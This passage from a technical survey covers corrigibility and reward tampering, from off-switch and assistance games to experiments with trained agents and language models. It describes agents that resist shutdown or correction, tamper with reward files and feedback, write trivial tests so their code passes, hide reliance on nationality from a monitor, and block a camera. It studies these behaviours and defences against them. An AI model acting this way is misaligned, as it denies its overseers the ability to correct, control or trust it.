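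Making a robot as uncertain as possible is a poor way to make it defer. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produced the most value when the variance of its belief matched that of the correct Bayesian posterior. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but worse at choosing which action to propose, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

### When disobedience pays

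The off-switch game has a single decision, whereas an assistant receives many orders and learns from each. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that receives an order at every step and decides whether to follow it. They prove that a robot that acts on the correct posterior gets at least as much reward on average as one that always obeys. The two behave identically only if the person never errs. As the robot learns what the person wants, it follows fewer mistaken orders and eventually obeys only the correct ones. The less rational the person is, the more the robot eventually gains by disobeying, though it also learns more slowly because the orders are noisier evidence.

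This advantage depends on the robot's model. Suppose the robot can bring in a rock and a diamond together, do nothing, or take one of each away, and it considers only the values of rocks and diamonds. Bringing in the pair is best if its total value is positive, and taking it away is best if that value is negative, so doing nothing is never the single best action. The robot therefore has no reason to prefer doing nothing, even if the user orders it to because a vase stands in the way. This example is adapted from one of the paper's proofs.

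Milli and her co-authors found that a robot whose model omits something the person cares about obeys too little, while a robot whose model includes irrelevant features obeys more. They recommend erring on the side of obedience. One way to do this is to use the maximum-likelihood estimate, the reward function that makes the person's orders most probable, without a prior that could outweigh them. This robot follows the first order if any reward function in its model makes that order the best one, provided the model allows large enough rewards. If it disobeys the first order, its model is probably missing something, and it can become more obedient in response.

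### A sign error in the reward model

Carey (2017) shows in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* how a single programming error can remove the incentive to accept shutdown in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), also called the assistance game. A robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth $2 - 52\theta$. Only the person knows $\theta$, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that a programmer got a sign wrong, in which case the robot calculates $2 + 52\theta$ instead.

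The faulty robot believes that the risky action is worth 2 or 54. Both values exceed 1, so it takes that action whatever the person says and whatever it believes about $\theta$. In 5% of games the person loses 50 as a result, which lowers the average by 2.5. The person can never gain more than 2, so the average result is negative whatever orders they give.

Carey then adds a shutdown option worth 0, along with several attempts to make the robot use it.

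| Change to the game | What the faulty robot does | Best average result for the person |
|---|---|---|
| The person can order a shutdown | Ignores the order, since 0 is less than 2 or 54 | Negative |
| Code forces the robot to obey shutdown orders | Shuts down | 0.9 |
| The same, but the robot can avoid the place where the button works | Goes round it | Negative |
| The same, with a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, but so does a robot without the error | 0 |
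| The same, with a reward for shutting down equal to what the robot expects from continuing | Shuts down if the detour costs it a little, goes round if the detour gains it a little | 0.9 or negative |

The last row is a simple version of *utility indifference*, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010. It fails here because a trivial gain, such as reusing the button's parts, can determine whether the robot avoids the button.

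The theorems about obedience don't protect the person because they assume a correct posterior, and the faulty robot's posterior will never converge on the truth. Carey chose the numbers to make the point, so they don't indicate how often such errors would be disastrous. But the error is ordinary, and a mistaken prior could have the same effect. He also describes a robot that follows orders for a trial period and becomes autonomous only if its model predicted those orders well, a test that Milli and colleagues proposed. If its model doesn't distinguish shutting down from some harmful action, the robot will predict every order correctly during the trial and then keep taking the harmful action.

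Carey recommends a small shutdown module that overrides the rest of the system and has code that programmers can verify. The rest of the system should have no incentive to remove the module and a slight incentive to keep it, even if the system's reward function, prior or list of actions is wrong. He thinks designers could build this into an assistance game.

### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about $U$ only from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs, and then decide what to do. *Updated deference* develops this possibility into a general objection. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* attributes the objection to Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

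Suppose an AI considers three goals equally likely to be the right one. It can fully achieve any one of them, which is worth 1 if that goal is right and 0 otherwise. If it picks a goal now, its expected value is ⅓. If the humans shut it down and pursue the right goal themselves, less competently, the expected value is perhaps 0.6, so the AI prefers shutdown to picking now. But it could also prevent the shutdown, find out from the humans which goal is right, and then achieve it. If finding out reduces the value by 0.05, this option is worth 0.95, and the AI prefers it to shutdown.

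Once an AI has learned everything it can, it has no further reason to defer. Any remaining uncertainty makes no difference, because the AI maximises the average of the remaining candidate reward functions as if that were a fixed goal. An AI that foresees this will resist shutdown now, while it is still uncertain.

Making human behaviour less informative does not fix the scheme. The AI defers only if it expects humans to pursue the right goal, and in that case it can learn the goal by watching them. If their behaviour fits every remaining candidate goal and serves each one well, the AI can probably find behaviour that serves them all even better. The same problem arises if the designers try to replace the rule by which the AI learns its goal. The AI judges the replacement by the goal its current rule would lead it to, and resists.

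This resistance harms people only if the AI ends up with the wrong goal. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022; CHAI is the Center for Human-Compatible AI) illustrates this with an AI that will fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI has a reason to ask people about the colour, but no reason to let them live after they answer.

Russell replies that the example requires a prior that gives every acceptable goal zero probability, which no designer should choose. If further observation might do harm, the AI will ask permission to observe, for the same reason that it asks before any other action. If the prior excludes the true goal but includes one that would give people 99.9% of the attainable value, they would probably still do far better than on their own.

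Yudkowsky answers that the AI stops learning when gathering more evidence isn't worthwhile, even if it is uncertain, and that it can foresee this point and defend itself in advance. He expects every learning rule anyone can currently state to end up far from human values. Even a correct rule would not make the AI accept correction, although nobody would need to correct it.

The post concludes that the disagreement is about whether the AI's model of human values could be wrong in a way that evidence can't correct. A broad prior over reward functions does not settle this in Russell's favour, because a wrong likelihood can mislead an agent even when its prior includes the true reward function. His 99.9% example also assumes what designers would need to show, because it measures the error by its results. A reward function that omits only vases may look almost right and still lead to the loss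 of every vase. But the argument for resistance assumes that the AI can learn easily and reliably from other sources. If the AI expects the humans' decision to reveal something it can't learn any other way, the off-switch theorem still applies.

Later work mostly treats deference as conditional. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists three conditions: calibrated uncertainty, a sufficiently rational person, and no better source of the same information. It still describes the off-switch result as the strongest available reply to the concerns it raises about AI systems that resist human override. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) adds that the result assumes an agent that already tries to serve human utility, which is an unsolved problem. It also cites *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* to show that when information is incomplete, shutting down may not be best even if a person requests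 it.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac also calculate how much their robot that interprets people as if they were working alone can learn from a rational person. The limit arises when every action that is best for the person's real goal is also best for some other goal. Suppose the real goal has $k$ best actions and the other has $m \geq k$. After seeing one of the shared actions, a robot that gave the real goal a probability of $b$ gives it at most

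$$\frac{b/k}{b/k + (1-b)/m}$$

which is always below 1 if $b$ is. If $k = m$, the action teaches the robot nothing.

Other proposals rely less on uncertainty. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models shutdown as part of an assistance game by attaching a shutdown instruction to each action. The aim is an agent that neither blocks nor triggers the shutdown mechanism and otherwise works effectively. As its title indicates, the paper argues that uncertainty is not enough, and that the agent also needs utilities in which some considerations outweigh any amount of others. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) claims that a small set of explicit utilities guarantees corrigibility in an adapted off-switch game with incomplete information. *Corrigibility Transformation* proposes a procedure that modifies any goal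 so that an agent pursuing it accepts updates. With these approaches, the designer no longer depends on the agent's opinion of the user, but has to specify the added part of the objective correctly.

### Optimising the present reward function

Current-reward optimisation also tries to avoid resistance to correction without relying on the agent's beliefs about the user. Everitt and Hutter trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on Gödel machines, published in 2007. These are hypothetical programs that can rewrite any part of their own code, including the reward function. Schmidhuber used current-reward optimisation to keep them from rewriting it for easy reward. At step $t$, the agent maximises

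$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=t+1}^{m} R(S_i; \Theta^R_t)\right]$$

A later change to the reward function can still affect which states come about, because the agent will then act differently. How the agent treats the reward function depends on whether it accounts for this time-inconsistency (TI) when planning.

A *TI-considering* agent predicts that its later actions will follow whatever reward function it has at that time. In the 2021 grid, where the initial function wrongly rewards rocks, the agent expects a reward of 2 per step if it brings in two rocks and avoids the user. If it visits the user, it will later take the rocks out and bring in the diamond, which the initial function scores at −1. It therefore avoids the user. It also leaves the parameter tiles alone, because changing them would make its later actions work against its current goal.

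In 2008 Stephen Omohundro argued that AI systems would generally have an incentive to preserve their goals in this way. According to Claim 6 of the 2021 version, if the implemented reward function is private, state-based and uninformative about how the world works, the only instrumental goal a TI-considering agent can have for that function is to preserve it.

A *TI-ignoring* agent plans as if it would follow its current reward function for the rest of the episode. It predicts the same later actions whether or not it meets the user, so it neither avoids the user nor steps on the parameter tiles. If the user stands on its shortest route to a rock, it takes that route, receives the correction, and starts collecting diamonds. The idea comes from Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong's 2016 work on safely interruptible agents.

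A TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence the implemented reward function if that function is private and state-based (Claim 7). This claim is stronger than those for direct learning and the counterfactual design, under which the agent may still have a motive to seek information. It doesn't require the function to be uninformative, because the agent plans as if it would never see later versions of the function. For example, the agent would not tamper with a parameter just to learn which door the user comes through to fix it.

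Both variants need *query access*, the ability to run the reward function on imagined states. The TI-ignoring agent can use an ordinary planner, while the TI-considering agent must work backwards from the last step to find the best action for every combination of state and reward function. An agent that learns by trial and error may be either type, depending on its algorithm. Everitt and Hutter suggest that Q-learning, which assumes the best possible action at the next step, may naturally ignore changes to the reward function. Some variants of SARSA, which learns from the action the agent takes next, may take them into account.

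Everitt, Kumar and Hutter report a small experiment in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*. The agent moves rocks and diamonds in a grid where it can also push the words that define the reward, as in the puzzle game *Baba Is You*. A standard agent soon learned to push the reward word and collect the more plentiful rocks. The current-reward agent learned two separate estimates, one for the number of rocks in the goal area and one for the number of diamonds, and maximised whichever the current words rewarded. It received less reward than the standard agent but did much better at collecting diamonds. It could still push the reward word by accident, and would then collect rocks.

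A TI-ignoring agent is indifferent to changes in its reward function, so it also doesn't prepare for them. In the grid, as in Sokoban, an object pushed into a corner is stuck. Suppose the present function rewards only rocks, and there is a 50% chance that the user will soon start to value diamonds as well. Pushing the only diamond into a corner lets the agent deliver a rock one step sooner, for a gain of 1. If the user does come to value diamonds, the agent loses the 10 it could have earned from this one over the rest of the episode. A TI-ignoring agent pushes the diamond into the corner. A direct learner that knows the odds goes round the diamond, because the expected loss of 5 outweighs the gain of 1.

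### The designs side by side

The table assumes that the reward function or user-provided data are private, state-based and uninformative about how the world works.

| | Direct learning | Counterfactual reward function | Current reward, considering changes | Current reward, ignoring changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive removed | To falsify the user's data | To change the implemented function for easier reward | To change the implemented function for easier reward | To influence the implemented function at all |
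| Incentive left | To learn what the user wants, possibly by harmful means | To learn what the user would have implemented, possibly by harmful means | To preserve the present function, even against the user | None towards the implemented function |
| What the designer must specify | A prior and a likelihood | A safe policy and assumptions that link actual to counterfactual updates | A reward function that the agent can query | A reward function that the agent can query |
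| Computation | Planning over states and beliefs | The same, plus a simulation of the safe policy | Planning over states and reward functions | Ordinary planning |
| Response to correction | Weighs it as evidence and may disregard it | Disregards it if the safe policy would not have led to it | Tries to avoid it, but follows the new function once it is in place | Follows it, but neither seeks nor avoids it |
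| Preparation for new goals | Plans for every goal it considers possible | Plans for every goal the user might have set under the safe policy | Tries to prevent them | None |

All four designs can still game a badly specified reward or tamper with its input. The TI-ignoring agent is weakly corrigible, but it has no reason to repair a broken communication channel or keep its actions reversible. A direct learner has reason to do both, but only while it expects to learn something useful from the user.

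The choice between the two current-reward agents depends on the main threat to the reward function. A TI-considering agent protects the function from accidents and intruders but also from its user, while a TI-ignoring agent accepts changes from all of them. The choice between direct learning and the TI-ignoring design depends largely on how far the designer trusts the likelihood. With an accurate likelihood, the direct learner asks early and avoids damage that the user would later regret. If the likelihood is wrong, the direct learner may ignore the user's corrections, whereas a TI-ignoring agent adopts any new reward function that the user manages to install.

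### A learner that ignores changes to its learning process

Everitt and Hutter suggest combining the two approaches. The agent learns the reward function by direct learning or the counterfactual method, but plans as if its present learning process will stay in place. If that process causes problems, the user can replace it with one that always outputs the current implemented reward function, which turns the agent into a TI-ignoring current-reward agent.

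The direct learner that trusts a fool who approves of everything expects 0.8 from asking the fool and 0.7 from asking the expert, but would really earn 0 and 0.7. Suppose the designers want to correct its likelihood. An agent that foresees the effect of the repair predicts that it will then ask the expert. Under its present likelihood, that is worth only 0.7, so it would give up as much as 0.1 in expected reward to prevent the repair. The combined agent expects to ask the fool whether or not the repair happens, so it values the future at 0.8 either way and has no reason to interfere. After the repair it asks the expert and earns 0.7.

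This addresses the part of the *updated deference* argument about replacing the learning rule, because the agent's resistance to replacement comes from foreseeing what the new rule would lead it to do. Until somebody replaces the rule, the agent still looks ahead to what it might learn about the user, asks questions and keeps options open.

The agent gives up some protection in return. A foreseeing learner would avoid software that made it understand every "no" as "yes", but the combined agent has no motive to avoid it and may install it by accident or let an intruder do so. It also doesn't prepare for goals that only a new learning process would give it, just as an agent optimising its current reward function doesn't prepare for a new reward function. To correct the agent, the user has to notice that something is wrong and still have access to the learning process, and the agent has no incentive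 to maintain that access. The agent may also have built helper programs that keep using the old process.

Everitt and Hutter give no separate algorithm for the combination, and their argument covers only changes to how the agent learns. Switching the agent off also stops it from acting, so an agent that foresees a shutdown may still resist it. To remove that motive as well, the designer would have to make the agent plan as if nobody will ever switch it off.

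## From the design to trained systems

The designs compared so far tell a planner what to maximise. A planner such as Algorithm 4 contains its objective as a formula and picks the policy that scores best by it. Most present systems are neural networks, and their objective sits outside them, in a training program. The network acts, the program computes a reward, and it then adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to make well-rewarded actions more probable. In the simplest version, called a policy gradient, the adjustment after action $a$ in state $s$ is

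$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, r\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

where $r$ is the number the program received and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The rule takes no account of what the number was supposed to measure.

A direct learner that plans will evaluate a tampering action before taking it, and if its likelihood is correct, it expects to learn nothing from falsified data. In training, the network acts first, perhaps tampering by accident, and a program then estimates the intended reward from the recorded data. If the action corrupted the data in a way the likelihood doesn't cover, the estimate may be higher, and training then makes the network more likely to repeat the action. The agent still can't change the intended reward function, but the estimate used for training is stored as a number on a machine, where the agent might be able to change it.

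Everitt, Hutter and colleagues limit their claims to the choice of objective. They say they address only outer alignment, which concerns the training process, and not inner alignment, which concerns the resulting model. Hubinger and colleagues drew this distinction in 2019. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues model agents that learn while deployed, in the same environment that computes their reward. They expect many of their results to carry over to systems that gather data and learn from it in separate phases, but leave the details to later work.

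### What a trained network ends up pursuing

A network can earn full reward in training by pursuing something that merely coincides with the intended goal. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. In 2022 Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin was always at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end. The reward function was correct, and the agent had not tampered with it.

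Alexander Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) objects more generally that a trained agent need not want reward at all, because reward only sets how much training strengthens the computations that led to an action. Suppose someone presses a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Training then strengthens computations that mostly concern rubbish and bins. The robot may later work out that it could get reward by pressing the button, and still not want to press it.

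The argument that a standard agent will tamper applies to agents that maximise observed reward. A trained network may not do this, in which case a latent reward may solve a problem the network doesn't have. But removing the motive to tamper from the objective doesn't guarantee that the trained network lacks it. If high approval and the intended reward always went together in training, a network trained on a perfect direct-learning objective could still come to pursue approval.

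Training does not always produce the behaviour it rewards. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to summarise loan applications, with a monitor that penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. In one experiment they accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, so training rewarded such mentions, but the model still didn't mention nationality. They think it already tended to avoid the subject, so it rarely produced mentions for the reward to reinforce.

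Trained agents can also learn to use a shortcut that the optimal policy would not. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which agents earned reward for relieving simulated needs and could also reset those needs with an easy action. Solving the task was optimal under that reward, but the agents learned to press the reset and stopped solving the task. Checking only the optimal policy would not have revealed a problem with this reward function.

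An incentive analysis is therefore less predictive of a trained network's behavior than of a planner's. It is still relevant because when a network happens to tamper and its reward rises, training reinforces the tampering, regardless of the network's goal at the time.

### Tampering in trained systems

In a newer experiment, Metoyer tested whether a reward function chosen by automated search resists tampering better. The search tried 240 candidates, none of them with a reset action available. Metoyer classes the reset as input tampering because it changes the needs that the reward function reads. Metoyer then trained agents on one of the two selected reward functions, 20 with the reset action and 20 without. Averaged over all of training, agents succeeded 83% of the time without the reset action and 14% with it.

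Language models provide evidence closer to practical use. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024) showed that they sometimes alter files that define their reward function. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) points out that those files played no part in training, so the experiment did not show that training would have strengthened this behavior.

Hahm and colleagues study a less visible route, through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of a model's responses, and a second network (the reward model) learns to predict their choices. The first model is then trained to increase its predicted reward. The usual likelihood for the choices is the Boltzmann formula with two options and $\beta = 1$. Because the responses come from the model in training, that model influences the data that determine its reward. The data also include which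 response people preferred but not why they preferred it.

To exploit this, Hahm and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an openly available language model, to link answer quality to an irrelevant feature, the mention of "AI". The training data contained good answers that mention "AI" and poor answers that don't, all to prompts containing the phrase "can you". Following the standard procedure, they then had the model write four responses to each of 5,120 prompts, had another language model rank them for helpfulness and harmlessness, and paired the best with the worst. In 41.21% of pairs only the preferred response mentioned "AI", and in 0.12% only the rejected one did. When people did the ranking, the figures were 36.05% and 1.31%.

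The reward model learned to score responses higher when they contained the word "AI". Given two responses with similar content, it scored the one with "AI" higher in 76.9% of cases. Before training, 19.4% of the model's responses to test prompts contained the word. After training with either of two common methods, almost all of them did. A milder way to use a reward model is to draw several responses and keep the one it scores highest. The table shows how often that response contained "AI".

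| Link between the word and quality | One response drawn | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, mainly after the phrase "can you" | 20% | 60% |
| Strong, after any prompt | 45.4% | 97.2% |
| Weak | 11.0% | 33.2% |
| Negligible | – | No increase |

The same selection also amplified nine other biases, including brand promotion, claims that one gender is superior, and statements in favour of the model's continued existence.

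In Armstrong's terms this learning process is riggable, because if the model wrote different responses, the learned reward function would on average be different. A latent reward would remove only part of the problem. In four further tests the researchers used outside reward models that gave higher scores to responses *without* the word when the content was similar. Selection still favoured responses with the word, because those were the better responses available. Even the intended reward function might have chosen them. A direct learner would have an advantage at an earlier stage. Since the data fit both a reward for quality and a reward for the word, it could request a comparison between two equally good answers, only one of which contains "AI".

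The existing remedies that reduced the bias also led to lower-quality responses. Two reward models designed to resist irrelevant features kept the share of biased responses to at most 59% and 67%, but the trained models then beat the original only 64% and 70% of the time. With a third, the share of biased responses reached 100%, and the trained model beat the original more than 90% of the time. Hahm and colleagues deliberately created the link between word and quality. Their experiments show that the procedure will amplify such a link if one exists, but they leave open whether ordinary training produces such links by itself.

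### Decoupled approval

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) changes the training rule so that an action cannot corrupt its own evaluation. The agent learns from *approval*, a number $\delta(s, k)$ for how good the user thinks action $k$ would be in state $s$, including its long-term consequences. The agent therefore needs to consider only one step at a time. At each step it proceeds as follows.

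1. It draws an action $a$ and a query $k$ from its policy, independently of each other.
2. It carries out $a$, which leads to a new state $s'$.
3. It receives the user's approval of $k$, plus whatever corruption $c_{s'}$ the new state adds.
4. The training program makes $k$ more or less probable according to this number, and does not reinforce $a$.

If $a$ was an act of tampering, it corrupts the verdict on an unrelated action. Suppose the user gives working an approval of 1 and tampering an approval of 0, and tampering adds 10 to the number that arrives. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent tampers.

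| Training rule | Average feedback on working | Average feedback on tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 10 |
| Decoupled | $1 + 10p$ | $10p$ |
| Decoupled, if tampering inflates only verdicts on tampering | 1 | $10p$ |

Under the decoupled rule working stays ahead by 1, however often the agent tampers. The general proof for policy gradients splits the average update into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k) + c_{s'})\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big]$$

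The last factor is zero because the probabilities of all actions always sum to 1. The average update is therefore the same as it would be with uncorrupted approval. The split is possible only because the agent draws $a$ and $k$ independently and the corruption doesn't depend on the query.

Uesato and colleagues think this second condition is too strong for many real settings. In the last row of the table, which violates it, training favours tampering when $p$ is above 0.1 and discourages it when $p$ is below 0.1. This fits their suspicion that some protection remains as long as the agent rarely tries such actions. If tampering overwrites every answer with the same constant, the agent cannot learn anything.

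The method was tested in a simulated three-dimensional world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks stores the agent's feedback, so the agent can change the stored feedback by moving the blocks. An episode counted as tampering if the stored number was ever wrong by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on true rewards, which the blocks cannot affect | 6% | 14.8 |
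| Standard | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |

The first agent had nothing to gain from the blocks, so its 6% indicates how often an agent disturbs them by accident. Much of the improvement over the standard agent came from approval and one-step optimisation, before decoupling was added. Unlike the standard agent, the agents with ordinary approval did not seek out opportunities to tamper, but they still took those they met on the way to the apples. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may not hold for other tasks, especially those where a single action can set off a long series of events.

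The Q-learning version needs a statistical correction because it updates some actions more often than others. Without the correction, the agent tampered in 19% of episodes instead of 12%, even though the feedback function was the same. The reward function alone is therefore not enough to tell what a training method favours.

The agent in this method learns from reward numbers it observes instead of inferring a latent reward. The method breaks only the link between an action and the corruption of that action's score. It needs no prior or likelihood, and it works with standard neural networks. But the agent has no uncertainty about what the user wants, so it has no reason to ask better questions or maintain the feedback channel. It neither pursues nor avoids corruption. The user also has to judge actions that the agent never carries out. In the experiment, a network trained on the true rewards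 supplied these judgements, so the results don't show how well people would judge such actions.

### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It also trains an agent one step at a time on an overseer's opinion, but it doesn't separate the query from the action. At each step the agent maximises

$$r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The method targets exploits that take several steps, in which an early action pays off only because it prepares a later one. A training rule that never passes later rewards back to earlier actions gives the agent no reason to prepare them. Farquhar and colleagues prove with a causal influence diagram that the agent has an incentive to control the state and rewards of the present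 step, but not later ones.

The MONA paper compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, using the same rewards for both methods. In the first, a language model writes tests for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. It receives reward for correct tests, whether or not they cover the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, and its code passed them but did badly on a separate, thorough set. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests and higher on the thorough ones.

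In the second environment, a loan task, the model first rewrites an application without the applicant's nationality, then decides from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicts the right decision and the applicant's cash flow predicts it 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, although the monitor found almost no mention of it. When the researchers changed only the nationality, performance fell sharply. The MONA model scored about as high as it could without using nationality, and the same change did not affect its performance.

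In the third environment, a gridworld, an agent gets a reward of 1 for pushing a box into a hole, and the episode ends when a camera detects this. An agent that plans far enough ahead blocks the camera and pushes in two boxes. Blocking the camera brings no immediate reward, so the MONA agent doesn't learn to do it. The approval came from the value function of a well-behaved policy. When the researchers added noise to the approval, agents had to plan further ahead to do the task, but even with a lot of noise, they could do it well without blocking the camera at some planning horizon.

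These results depend on where the approval comes from. In one variant of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's opinion of a summary with a measure of how well a frozen copy of the model did when using it. The agent soon learned to write summaries that led the copy to use nationality. Approval has to be based on whether a plan *seems* good, without using what actually happened.

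Here too the reward is an observed number. MONA resembles current-reward optimisation in that it replaces later rewards with a judgement made before the consequences arrive. The agent may still gain by misleading the overseer within a single step. It will ask the user a question only if the overseer approves of asking, whereas a latent reward would give it its own reason to ask. MONA also gives up good plans that the overseer cannot recognise. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that top players at first took for a blunder, and a MONA agent would have had little chance of learning it. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems of 2025, whose failures they considered limited enough to catch by monitoring. They also note that MONA removes only the encouragement that reinforcement learning gives to multi-step exploits. A model that has acquired a character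 of its own may pursue them anyway.

### Discounting uncertain rewards

Uncertainty about the reward can also enter training directly. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) scores each action by

$$\text{score} = \frac{\mu}{1 + w_m \sigma_m + w_h \sigma_h}$$

where $\mu$ is the average of several value estimates, $\sigma_m$ measures how far those estimates disagree, and $\sigma_h$ measures how far human annotators disagree about the reward. The designer chooses the weights $w_m$ and $w_h$. If both are 1, an action with an estimated value of 4 on which only the annotators disagree, with $\sigma_h = 3$, gets a score of $4/(1+3) = 1$.

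In Singha's gridworlds, certain "trap" squares give a high observed reward but harm the true objective. On a 6×6 grid, visits to the trap fell from 16.2 with ordinary Q-learning to about zero, and the average true return rose from −19.8 to −4.0. For a 10×10 grid, Singha gives two very different sets of visit counts, one falling from 141 to 10 and the other from about 4,290 to 274, though both are reductions of roughly 93%. Variants that estimated the uncertainty but did not discount the reward for it hardly helped.

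This is weak evidence about human feedback, because the annotators were three simple programs that Singha wrote to disagree about the traps. Their disagreement therefore gave the method a signal that marked the squares to avoid. If all three had made the same mistake about a trap, $\sigma_h$ would have been zero there.

The formula discounts uncertain values to make the agent cautious, whereas a direct learner tries to resolve its uncertainty. The formula has no probability distribution over intended reward functions, so the agent cannot calculate the value of an answer from the user. The discount may also reward tampering. If the agent in the example could pressure the annotators into agreeing on 4, its score would rise from 1 to 4. Singha's proof that uncertainty lowers the score assumes positive values. When an action's value is negative, the discount raises the score, for example from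 −4 to −1, so an uncertain bad action looks better than an equally bad one whose value is certain.

### Trained systems that estimate what the user wants

AssistanceZero, the house-building assistant, comes closer to direct learning than any of these three methods. But the training program had access to the true house plan after each episode, so the reward was latent only for the assistant. With real users, nobody has a record of the true plan, so the designer would have to train the predictor on what people say and do, and would again need a likelihood to interpret it.

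Turner's objection is weaker for the question-asking assistant in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, because the assistant explicitly computes its objective when it acts. The objection still applies to the language model that stands in for the user, because training shaped that model's answers.

In MONA's two language-model environments, as in the counterfactual design, the agent's standard of success doesn't depend on what its actions bring about later. But MONA uses the overseer's present opinion rather than an estimate of what the user would have asked for if the agent had followed a safe policy. Testing the counterfactual design in a language model would require that estimate and a way to check it against what users asked for when the agent did follow the safe policy.
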